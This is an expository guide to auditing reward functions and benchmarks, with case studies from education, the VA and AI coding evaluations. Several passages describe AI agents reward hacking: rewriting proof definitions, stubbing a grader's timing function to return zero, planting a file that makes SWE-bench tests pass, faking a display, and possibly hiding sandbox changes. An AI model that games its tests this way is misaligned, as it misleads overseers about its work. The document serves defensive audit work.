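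The team's own method can also miss changes, because some checks still rely on standard tools inside the sandbox. An agent that replaced several of these tools in a coordinated way could hide what it changed. The team hasn't seen this happen, and a search for writes to system directories would probably reveal an attempt, since every tool call is recorded in logs kept outside the sandbox.

The comparison also has to cover the right parts of each file. In one environment, a proof checker fingerprinted only the types of the definitions, so agents could rewrite the definitions' contents.

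### Missed effects and false alarms

A snapshot can't include everything an agent affects. A sent email stays sent even if the agent deletes its own copy. Agent-Diff leaves out notifications because the agent can't see them. But in AppWorld's dinner task, the duplicate request also created an extra notification, which a real coworker would notice. Reading a private file may not change anything. To catch such effects, the auditor needs logs of outgoing messages and file access, stored where the agent can't edit them.

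A comparison can also flag harmless changes, such as a new cache file. Zarov and colleagues had to fix 23 environments in which legitimate programs were blocked or results were hidden. They recommend measuring false alarms in real sessions and treating run-time warnings as information rather than grounds for blocking a program. In training, a false alarm that removes the agent's reward produces another false zero.

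Some side effects are legitimate. An agent may need to install a missing package to run a program, and a request to tidy a project could justify deleting dozens of files. Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark authors to accept every state that a successful agent could reach. Nobody can list all of these states for an open-ended request, so the benchmark author may have to protect a few things that must not change and have a person review a sample of the other changes.

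Each ignored field on an allowed-change list is a new exclusion. If the list ignores a "notes" field because agents often write in it, an agent can overwrite a person's notes without losing reward. Before using a list, the auditor should take a correct run, make an unwanted change in each ignored place and ask whether the user would object. Abrich's repaired tests for the song queue would fail this check. In one earlier run, the agent added the right songs but also started playing music, and both the original and the repaired tests passed the run.

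## Comparing the gain with outcomes measured independently

A comparison of snapshots covers only what the auditor thought to record, and a ledger of episodes counts every pass as a success. An auditor can also measure the intended result independently of the metric. If a coding model passes more tests, the software's maintainers should accept more of the model's patches. If they don't, part of the gain in the score probably didn't come from better work.

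### Choosing the outcome

An independent outcome has to meet four conditions. First, the party being scored doesn't produce it. A hospital that enters false dates in one report, for example, can enter them in another. In training, the outcome also shouldn't share a parser or grading model with the reward, because a single fault could then raise both.

Nobody should earn a reward from the outcome either, even indirectly. For example, a developer who uses the outcome to decide which version of a model to release will favour versions that happen to exploit gaps in the outcome measure.

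The outcome must include the cases that the metric leaves out. Deaths after discharge helped researchers judge the American readmissions programme because they included patients who never returned to hospital. A survey of users who received an edit would not have helped with Composer, because it would have missed users who got a clarifying question instead.

Finally, the auditor has to choose the outcome before seeing the results, because when there are many candidates, one is likely to change by chance. The same is true of neighbouring categories.

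### The share of a gain that carries over

The two measures usually have different units, so the auditor divides each change by the standard deviation of that measure's scores before the change:

carry-over share = (change in the independent outcome / its standard deviation) / (change in the metric / its standard deviation)

Suppose a developer rewards a customer-service model on an automatic score. The average score rises from 60 to 68 with a standard deviation of 20, a gain of 0.40 standard deviations. Outside reviewers read 400 random conversations from before the change and 400 from after it. Their average rating rises from 5.0 to 5.3 with a standard deviation of 2, a gain of 0.15 standard deviations. The carry-over share is 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.38.

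The reviewers' gain has a standard error of about √(1/400 + 1/400) = 0.07. If the automatic score covers 10,000 conversations in each period, its gain has a standard error of 0.014. Fieller's method, used earlier for the offset ratio, then gives a 95% range of 0.03 to 0.73 for the share of the gain that carried over. The auditor can conclude that some of the gain didn't carry over, but not whether the lost part was about a quarter or nearly all of the gain. With 1,600 reviewed conversations in each period, the range would narrow to about 0.20 to 0.55.

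A share below 1 can also come from noise. If half the variance in the reviewers' ratings is random disagreement, the standard deviation is √2 times what it would be otherwise. A fully real gain of 0.40 would then appear as 0.28, a share of 0.71. The best comparison is therefore with the share from an earlier period when nobody was rewarded on the metric. If the share was 0.7 then and is 0.38 now, noise in the ratings is unlikely to explain the fall.

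### Test scores in Texas

In the 1990s, Texas pupils' scores on the state's own test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), rose so much that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils.

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared these gains with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). A national panel sets out what NAEP should cover, outsiders choose the schools, and trained staff, rather than the classroom teacher, usually give the test. Each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, and nothing depends on the scores. The table compares Texas fourth graders in 1994 with those in 1998, in standard deviations. The shares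 are calculated from the published gains.

| Fourth-grade reading | Gain on TAAS | Gain on NAEP | Carry-over share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White pupils | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Black and Hispanic pupils | Above 0.31, up to 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.31 to 0.48 |

More than half of the gain on the state test therefore did not appear on NAEP, and Texas's policy may explain little of the rest, because reading scores rose across the country in the same years. White pupils in Texas gained 0.08 more on NAEP than white pupils nationally, and pupils of color in Texas gained no more than pupils of color elsewhere.

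The evidence of real improvement in Texas was better in mathematics. The state's fourth graders gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well above the national gain, although their gains on TAAS were larger. Eighth graders' gain on NAEP was only slightly above the national gain.

The two tests also gave different results on inequality. On NAEP, the gap between white and black pupils in fourth-grade reading was one standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than in 1994. On TAAS, the gap had shrunk to about half that size.

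A smaller experiment had prompted the statewide comparison. Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils took TAAS. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the other two, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. But a school's average on TAAS was almost unrelated to its averages on the other tests, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.21. The schools weren't a representative sample, and with only 20 of them, a measured correlation of 0.02 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.43 to 0.46.

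NAEP doesn't fully meet the condition about excluded cases. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas increasingly excluded pupils with disabilities from testing, while the country as a whole excluded fewer. More Texas pupils also dropped out or repeated a year. These changes could have raised the NAEP averages too, which would make the true carry-over share smaller. Some pupils had also reached the top of the TAAS scale, so the test probably understated their gains. Correcting for this would also lower the share.

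Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* points out that the paper seemed to contradict another team at the same research institute, which had praised Texas's progress on NAEP. But according to Klein and colleagues, the other team compared NAEP scores between states after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds. Texas could do well in that comparison and still have inflated scores on its own test.

### Waiting times in Phoenix

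An auditor can sometimes measure the same cases again instead of finding a different outcome. In 2014 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) did this at the Phoenix veterans' hospital, after whistleblowers said staff were hiding long waits. The VA aimed to see patients within 14 days, and reported waits helped determine awards and pay rises for the hospital's leaders.

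The VA Office of Inspector General randomly sampled 226 first primary care appointments from fiscal year 2013 for its interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014).

| The same 226 appointments | Reported by the hospital | Measured again |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
| Waited more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |

Sampling error can't explain the difference, because both columns describe the same patients. Most of the difference came from the time between a veteran's request and the day someone created the appointment, which the hospital's figures left out.

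Even the 115-day figure leaves out some of the longest waits, because the sample contained only completed appointments and so excluded anyone still waiting. The interim report found 1,700 veterans who were waiting for primary care but weren't on the official electronic list, which had about 1,400 names. A separate report of newly enrolled patients listed 1,138 people who had waited 200 days on average, and only 53 of them were on the official list. By August, the VA Office of Inspector General's final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), had raised the number missing from the list to over 3,500.

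The inspectors also asked 79 employees how they scheduled appointments. Thirty said they had entered the wrong "desired date", which made the wait appear to be zero days. Eleven said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days, or been told to, by rebooking the same appointment with a later desired date. Twenty-eight had made or received printouts of patients' details, and staff kept these in their desks for days or weeks before adding the patients to the system.

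Some patients were treated elsewhere during a long wait for primary care. At least a quarter of the 226 patients had received other care at the hospital, for instance in its emergency department. The inspectors reviewed 3,409 patients' records and found that 28 patients had experienced clinically significant delays in care. Six of the 28 had died, but the inspectors couldn't establish that late care had caused any deaths.

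### Gold reward models

For AI training, researchers can build an artificial outcome that covers every case and is not rewarded. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model is trained on comparisons between answers to predict which one a judge would prefer. In their experiment, a large "gold" reward model replaced the human judges, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model only to measure the result.

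At first both scores rose. With more optimisation, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score peaked and fell. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one the proxy liked best, the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones. The gold score peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α / β.

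For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score rises to 2.5 at d = 5 and falls to 1.6 by d = 8. A carry-over share calculated from the start of training would still be positive at d = 8, even though the answers are now getting worse as the proxy score rises. An auditor should therefore also calculate the share for the most recent stretch of training.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reduced the decline by training several proxies and giving less credit to answers that the proxies scored differently. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that using several proxies doesn't eliminate the decline, because they can all have the same error. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar declines in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

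A gold model is easy to query, but it is only a substitute for people's judgement. If it misses something people would notice, the experiment can't reveal the error.

### Patches that maintainers would accept

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used human judges to check results on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and decided whether they would accept each one. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

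The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted 68% of them, although the projects had merged every one. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a 34% acceptance rate becomes 50%. On this scale, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the automatic pass rate, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 29 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

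METR's intervals don't include the uncertainty in the human baseline. That baseline uses only 47 human fixes, so their true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The model with a 34% acceptance rate could then score from 42% to 62% relative to the human baseline.

The difference between the trends is much less certain than the gap. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. Based on the number of passing patches and the models' release dates, the pass rate rose by roughly 28 points a year, which gives a carry-over share of about 0.66 for adjusted pass rates. Even if the 28 points are exact, the range for that share is about 0.3 to just over 1. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at release, the difference in trends fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

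Commenters on *Are LLMs not getting better?* object that the models weren't consistently flagships and that the sample stops before a noticeable improvement with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR acknowledges that newer models might give different results. It also doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review.

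METR's outcome has an exclusion too. In its main analysis, METR assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests, so a model gets no credit for a good patch that the tests wrongly reject. METR checked 31 failing patches for 27 bug reports and found a valid patch for only one of the reports. However, it didn't choose these patches at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

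OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) suggests that wrongful rejections are a bigger problem. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. Some of METR's gap could disappear if maintainers also reviewed the failing patches.

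### More code, few extra releases

Other outcomes measure what happens after a patch is accepted. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, which reduces the chance that the comparison group was also using AI. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool studied: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

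| Stage | Activity compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, but the ratio of these figures would be misleading because they cover different sets of tools. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. The 30% should therefore be compared with the 140% rise in commits from the other two kinds of tool, which gives a ratio of 0.21. For autocomplete alone, commits rose by 36% and releases by 10%, a ratio of 0.28. These are ratios of percentage changes, so they can't be compared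 directly with the standardised shares for Texas.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared, but total use of apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to attract a modest audience. The researchers can't tell whether these apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet. Their data also omit software that companies write for internal use.

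These low ratios don't require anyone to have cheated. People still have to review code, test it and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work that reaches a stage and the human effort there, so extra code is a poor substitute for review. With equal weights, chosen for illustration, the standard formula is

output = (0.5 × incoming work⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

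If both inputs start at 1 and human effort stays fixed, doubling the incoming work raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of incoming work would raise it by only 26%. Bottlenecks at several stages could therefore produce a large gap on their own.

### Objections to the comparison

The most common objection is that the two measures cover different things. A state test can reasonably include material that NAEP doesn't, and a real gain in that material won't fully carry over to NAEP. Klein and colleagues accept that the trends don't have to match, but they question how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas. The auditor can test this objection by comparing gains on the content that both measures cover. If pupils improved on that content only when the questions closely resembled old state tests, differences in subject matter can't explain the gap.

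Outcomes can also lag behind the metric. A useful app, for example, may need more than three months to find its users. The auditor should decide in advance how long to wait for the outcome, and measure it at several points along the way. If the outcome is only delayed, it should start low and rise, whereas a gain that came only from an exclusion should never appear in the outcome.

The people who supply the independent data may also leave out cases. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes this problem in a trial of how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers declined to take part or held back some of their work, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. The auditor should therefore list the exclusions in the independent outcome as carefully as those in the metric.

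An independent outcome also loses its value once people start to optimise it. Klein and colleagues suggest using one set of tests for decisions about pupils and another for decisions about schools, with occasional audit tests to check the gains. An AI developer faces the same problem when choosing between versions. If 20 versions are equally good and the independent outcome has a standard error of two points, the version that looks best will on average score about 3.7 points above its true level by chance. Measuring the chosen version again on new cases removes this bias, provided the developer doesn't switch versions whenever the second result is disappointing.

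### Finding the cause of a gap

A low carry-over share suggests something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the exclusion. Klein and colleagues didn't know why the Texas scores diverged, but they thought narrow test preparation was a plausible reason, since the state released its questions every year and the next year's test looked much the same.

The auditor can narrow the search by calculating the share separately for cases where each exit in the inventory was available and cases where it wasn't. If 0.7 of the gain carries over on tasks where the environment never crashes, but only 0.1 on tasks where it often does, the auditor should investigate the crash exit first. Reviewers can help by recording why they reject a case. METR's maintainers noted whether a patch had poor code quality, broke other code or failed to fix the bug. The pass rate rose sharply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude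 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug. For those patches, the auditor should start by checking what the tests leave out.

In Phoenix, the inspectors found the cause by comparing dates in the records and interviewing schedulers. Computer logs could have shown who changed which dates, but some of the scheduling system's audit controls weren't switched on. The inspector general asked the VA to enable them at all its medical facilities, and the VA did so before the interim report came out.

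## Dividing audit effort across many environments

Having maintainers review patches or inspectors interview schedulers takes hours of skilled work, and a large training run has too many definitions to check them all that way. Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1 on 147 environments with about 2.2 million tasks. During the run they merged 305 fixes across 114 code repositories, and each of their audit rounds covered at least 10,000 sessions. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, one of Xiaomi's training steps has roughly 25,000 attempts averaging 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each, so someone who read 150 attempts would cover about 0.6% of the step.

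The auditor therefore has to choose what to examine, and the number of tasks is a poor guide. Science and education environments contain 85% of Avalon-M1's tasks but make up only 22 of its 147 environments. The training system picks an environment first and then a task within it, so that large task collections don't dominate. If it picked every environment equally often, a task from the industrial and infrastructure group, which has 199 tasks in four environments, would on average come up about 1,700 times as often as one from science and education. An auditor who drew tasks at random would then devote 85% of the audits to environments that supply about 15% of the training episodes. It is better to sample from the episodes the model ran, because a defect can affect training only through those.

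### Shared code before single tasks

The most efficient place to begin is the code that many tasks share, such as a grader, an answer parser or a template for generating tasks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips. The grader times each program with an ordinary Python function. An agent can replace that function with one that always returns zero, which makes the program look infinitely fast. All 100 tasks in the set they studied use the same grader, so the trick works on every one, and auditing the tasks separately would mean finding the same flaw 100 times.

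SWE-bench, the larger collection from which SWE-bench Verified comes, has a similar weakness. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a nine-line file that makes almost all of the benchmark's tests report success. The testing software loads the file automatically, and SWE-bench doesn't remove it before grading.

Shared code can also make honest work fail. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repairs SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 longer programming tasks. The original testing software sometimes started up to 128 parallel processes for a small test file and crashed without running any tests. Limiting it to four processes fixed the problem on 239 tasks.

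Developers often make the same mistake in environments with separate code. In 60 of Avalon-M1's environments, some form of the reference answer reached the model, most often through feedback text, metadata or error messages. Once an auditor has found one such leak, searching every environment's logs for the same pattern takes far less work than auditing each environment from scratch.

For each shared component, the auditor should list the environments that use it and add up their shares of the training episodes. This sum is the component's exposure. Some defects are specific to one task and need a separate audit. For example, Zhong and colleagues describe a task that asks agents to set up a virtual display, and agents faked the display in three independent ways.

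### How many samples are enough

If a defect affects a share q of episodes, the chance that n randomly chosen episodes include at least one affected episode is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a defect affects q = 2% of episodes and an auditor samples n = 150, the chance that the sample includes at least one affected episode is 95%. If the auditor recognises the defect in only half of the affected episodes, q is effectively 1% and they need about 300 episodes for the same chance of finding it.

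If an auditor finds no defect in n random episodes, then by the *rule of three* the 95% upper bound on the defect's frequency, q, is about 3/n. This comes from solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 150 clean episodes, the defect could still affect up to 2% of all episodes.

Zhong and colleagues used a language model to judge whether agents had really cheated. They then manually checked the first 49 environments with a confirmed hack and found no false alarms. By the rule of three, up to 6% of such environments could still be false alarms, or about 20 of the 323 they reported. This bound assumes that the first 49 resemble the rest.

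Both formulas require independent samples. Suppose three of 147 environments have a defect that affects every episode. If the auditor picks ten environments at random and reads 15 episodes from each, the sample has 150 episodes but only a 19% chance of including any of the three. Reading one episode from every environment would include all three and take three fewer episodes.

### Estimating the defect rate

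A developer may want to know what share of training has a defective reward. To estimate this, the auditor can divide the environments into groups, sample each group separately and combine the results. *Neyman allocation*, a standard method in survey sampling, minimises the uncertainty of the combined estimate when every audit costs the same:

audits in a group = total audits × W√(p(1 − p)) / (sum of W√(p(1 − p)) over all groups)

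W is the group's share of training and p is its suspected defect rate. The square root measures how much individual results vary within the group, and is largest at p = 50%, where the outcome of each audit is hardest to predict. The groups and rates below are invented.

| Group | Share of training | Suspected defect rate | W√(p(1 − p)) | Audits out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-established environments | 60% | 5% | 0.131 | 87 |
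| Recently changed environments | 30% | 20% | 0.120 | 80 |
| New environments | 10% | 40% | 0.049 | 33 |

If the suspected rates are right, 13% of all training is defective, and the estimate under Neyman allocation has a standard error of 2.12 percentage points. Dividing the 200 audits in proportion to training share, as 120, 60 and 20, raises the standard error to 2.24 points. Proportional allocation would need 24 more audits, or 224 in total, to match Neyman allocation. An auditor with no idea of the defect rates therefore loses little by using the training shares alone.

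Whatever the allocation, the auditor must weight each group's result by its share of training. The 200 audits above would find about 34 defects, and dividing 34 by 200 gives 17% instead of 13% because the sample over-represents the groups with more defects.

If costs differ, the auditor divides each group's term by the square root of its cost per audit, so an audit that costs four times as much halves the group's weight. The suspected rates can come from a small pilot. If the pilot finds no defects in a group, the auditor should use the upper bound from the rule of three rather than a rate of zero, because a zero rate would assign that group no audits and nobody would find out if the pilot had been wrong.

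### Finding the most damaging defects

An accurate estimate doesn't fix anything. When the aim is to find and repair the worst defects, the auditor should rank the candidates by

exposure × likelihood of a defect ÷ cost of the audit

If audits take equal effort in all three invented groups, this gives 60 × 0.05 = 3 for the long-established environments, 30 × 0.20 = 6 for the recently changed ones and 10 × 0.40 = 4 for the new ones. The long-established group gets the most audits in the estimate but comes last in the search, because most of its audits would find nothing.

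The ranking is more useful for individual components, whose exposures and costs differ much more. These numbers are also invented:

| Candidate | Exposure (% of training) | Likelihood | Cost in hours | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer parser used by many environments | 40 | 10% | 4 | 1.0 |
| One environment that training uses often | 5 | 20% | 2 | 0.5 |
| One small environment with odd scores | 0.5 | 80% | 1 | 0.4 |
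| One task from a large collection | 0.001 | 30% | 2 | 0.00015 |

The parser comes first even though it is probably sound. The priority is the expected share of training, in percentage points, that an auditor would find to be affected per hour of work. This measure treats all defects as equally harmful, so the auditor should reduce the exposure proportionally for a defect that changes the reward only slightly. Exposure also changes during training as the system samples some environments more often and developers add others, so the ranking needs regular updates.

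### What should redirect an audit

A ranking made before training can't account for what the model later discovers. The audit rounds for Avalon-M1 therefore ran lightweight automatic checks on every session to decide which ones to examine more closely. Three of the four triggers below come from those checks. The fourth, a jump in reward, wasn't among them but is easy to add.

| Trigger | Possible defect | Innocent explanation | What to check first |
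|---|---|---|---|
| Many sessions at one exact score | A constant answer earns that score | Few scores are possible | The scores of trivial policies |
| A sudden jump in reward | A new exploit or a changed grader | The model learned something | Old attempts, regraded with the current grader |
| The best few sessions | An exploit that hasn't spread yet | Unusually good work | What the submitted work really does |
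| A rising error rate | Failing attempts end in errors | A busier cluster | A frozen model on the same machines |

Zarov and colleagues inspected the three best sessions in every environment, which takes a fixed 441 inspections per round if every environment has sessions in that round. This could catch an exploit before training makes it common. The team confirmed every finding in the raw records before acting on it.

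Alarms need strict thresholds when there are many environments. If each of 147 environments were checked once per round, a 5% false-alarm rate per check would produce about seven false alarms per round, and a 0.1% rate would produce about one every seven rounds. But a strict threshold makes small changes hard to detect. If a round of 10,000 sessions were spread evenly, each environment would have only 68. An error rate of 2% would produce one or two errors in that sample, and a rate of 6% about four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For small environments, the auditor should pool several rounds before testing for a change.

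Part of the audit effort must go to randomly chosen environments, because triggers detect only the kinds of defect that someone thought to look for. For example, two automated audits of SWE-Bench Pro flagged 200 of its 731 tasks. The repaired version changes 391 tasks, which include 68 of the flagged tasks and 323 of the 531 that neither audit had flagged. Dan and colleagues made most of those 323 edits in a final review of the whole set. Many of the edits only narrowed which tests a script runs, so the old versions may never have given a wrong grade. Others added requirements that the hidden tests enforced but the instructions had omitted.

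If 40 of the 200 audits in each round are random and none finds a defect, the upper bound on the defect rate is 7.5% after one round and 0.75% after ten rounds are pooled. Pooling is valid only if the defect rate stays roughly constant, which is doubtful while a model is learning new exploits, so the latest rounds should count most. The estimate should also exclude triggered cases, because they were already suspicious.

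### What past audits cost and found

Published audits differ widely in how they chose cases, and their results depend heavily on that choice. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, for a total of at least 828 reviews. Selecting failures is an efficient way to find tests that reject correct work, and the audit found many, but it tends to miss tests that accept wrong work, because a model that exploits such a test passes the task every time and keeps it out of the sample. The audit found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it reviewed, but that rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark because the audit left out 362 of the 500 tasks. The overall share of flawed tasks could be anywhere from 16% to 89%.

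OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro that began with all 731 tasks. An automated filter flagged 286. Investigator agents examined these in more depth, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents' review classed 200 tasks as broken, while the engineers classed 249 as broken, or 34% of the benchmark. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. Engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents' review.

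The 445 tasks that passed the filter got no such review, so the engineers' 34% leaves out any broken tasks among them. Reviewing a small random sample would have limited this uncertainty. If engineers had reviewed 60 of the 445 and found none broken, the rule of three would show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of that group was broken, which would put the overall rate between 34% and 37%.

To repair the same benchmark, 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the 200 flagged tasks, about two hours per task. At that rate, checking all 731 would take nearly 1,500 hours. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks. Of the rejected flags, 26 were for instructions that supposedly gave away the solution, so an auditor short of time could be more sceptical of that kind of flag.

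Automated audits cost much less. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models audited 50 bioinformatics tasks for less than 30 cents each. Rajan spent $2.51 auditing 400 successful attempts from Open-SWE-Traces, a public set of training data for coding models. He sampled each software project in proportion to its share of the data, which is the right design for estimating how much of the training is affected. Of the 384 attempts he could decide, nine (2.3%, 95% interval 1.2% to 4.4%) were wrong fixes that the tests had rewarded. But language models made all the final judgements, and he considers the rate a lower bound.

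| Audit | Cases selected | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that a model often failed | At least six engineers per task | 59.4% flawed |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, from an automated filter | Five engineers per task, plus agents | 249 broken according to engineers, 200 according to agents |
| Dan and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | 200 of 731 tasks, from two automated audits | 404 engineer-hours | 89 discarded, 68 repaired, 43 unchanged |
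| Zhong and colleagues | All 1,968 tasks in five benchmarks | Attacks by three models, 49 environments checked by hand | 323 hackable |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten whole benchmarks | Coding agents with little supervision | 219 flaws |
| Tu and colleagues | 50 bioinformatics tasks | Under $15 | 83.3% of the issues experts had identified in one set |
| Rajan, Open-SWE-Traces | 400 successful attempts, in proportion to use | $2.51 | 9 wrong fixes in 384 |

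These results can't be ranked by yield. A flaw in a shared grader counts as only one of Wang and colleagues' 219 but could affect hundreds of tasks. OpenAI counted both tests that reject good work and tests that are too lenient, whereas Zhong and colleagues counted only tasks that agents could pass by cheating. Zhong and colleagues' rate of 16% is lower than OpenAI's 59.4% partly because they attacked every task instead of choosing suspicious ones.

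The costs suggest running automated audits on every environment and having people check what those audits flag, plus a random sample of what they pass. Wang and colleagues make a similar case for automation, since someone has to repeat their 30-question manual checklist for every new or revised benchmark. They also have the auditing agent build a working exploit, which people can then check.

### Correcting for an auditor's mistakes

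An automated auditor misses some defects and flags some sound cases. Its *sensitivity* is the share of defective cases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of sound cases that it passes. If the true defect rate is p, then

flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

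Suppose the auditor flags 20% of cases, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The true defect rate is then (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. Among 1,000 cases, about 143 are defective, and the auditor flags 114 of them along with 86 of the 857 sound cases. So 43% of its flags are false alarms, despite its 90% specificity.

When defects are uncommon, the estimated true rate depends mostly on specificity. With the same 20% flagged, the estimate is 20% if specificity is 95%, and zero if it is 80%. A specificity below 80% would give a negative rate, which is impossible and would suggest that the auditor makes fewer false alarms on these cases than on the ones used to measure its specificity.

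The corrected rate is also less certain than the flagged share. Suppose the 20% flagged share comes from 200 random cases, and the auditor's accuracy is estimated from 100 cases known to be defective and 100 known to be sound. The 95% interval for the true rate is then roughly 3% to 25%. Nearly half of the variance comes from uncertainty about the auditor's specificity, so some of the budget should go to checking the auditor on sound cases.

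Published audits rarely report both sensitivity and specificity. The share of expert-identified issues that Tu and colleagues' system matched is similar to a sensitivity, but it counts issues instead of tasks and leaves out false alarms. With a sensitivity of 83.3% and 20% of tasks flagged, the true share of defective tasks could be anywhere from 0% to 24%, depending on the specificity. Checking the flagged cases by hand, as Dan and colleagues' engineers did, measures how many flags are correct but not how many defects the audits missed. An auditor should also measure accuracy on the environments being audited, since a detector's performance elsewhere may not carry over.

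### When to stop and when to start again

To estimate a defect rate, the auditor should set the highest acceptable rate before seeing any results. If the limit is 2%, 150 random episodes with no defects are enough at the 95% confidence level. A sample with one defect would need about 236 episodes. The auditor also has to choose the sample size in advance. Someone who plans to stop at 150 if all are clean, and to continue to 236 if one is defective, has about a 7% chance of accepting a true rate of 2%, rather than the intended 5%.

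An auditor searching for damaging defects can stop when the next candidate's priority is too low to justify the work. With a cut-off of 0.1 in the ranking above, the auditor would examine the parser and both environments but not the single task.

The overlap between two independent audits can indicate whether a search has missed much. The two automated audits of SWE-Bench Pro flagged 161 and 54 tasks, but only 15 were on both lists. The second audit therefore found about 9% of the tasks flagged by the first. If it found the same share of all defective tasks, the total would be 54 / 0.093, or about 580. This estimate is probably too high, because some flags were wrong and the audits used different methods that tended to find different defects. One compared instructions with tests, while the other studied failed attempts. Still, the small overlap was a good reason to review the whole set.

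Attacks need a stricter stopping rule, because a search can end without evidence that the grader has improved. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), one model attacks a grader, another repairs it, and the cycle repeats until the budget for rounds runs out or the attacker fails within its allowed attempts. Only the attacker's failure provides that evidence, so the auditor should record why the search ended.

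An attacker may stop finding exploits only because it is weak. In one version of Zhong and colleagues' KernelBench experiment, the attacker couldn't read the grader's code and tasks didn't share repairs. It ran out of exploits by the second round. But Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, still beat the repaired grader in 61% of its attempts, the same rate as before the repair. When the attacker could read the code and tasks shared repairs, it was still finding new exploits after 14 rounds, although the stronger models' attacks had stopped working by the eighth. An auditor should therefore stop only after a separate, stronger attacker has also failed.

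A clean result applies only to the definition and models audited. Engineers revised SWE-Bench Pro until about 700 tasks passed one automated audit, but the next two audits flagged 200 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks, sampled by project, from the finished version and hacked 23 of them. Another 35 tasks accepted patches that he couldn't classify.

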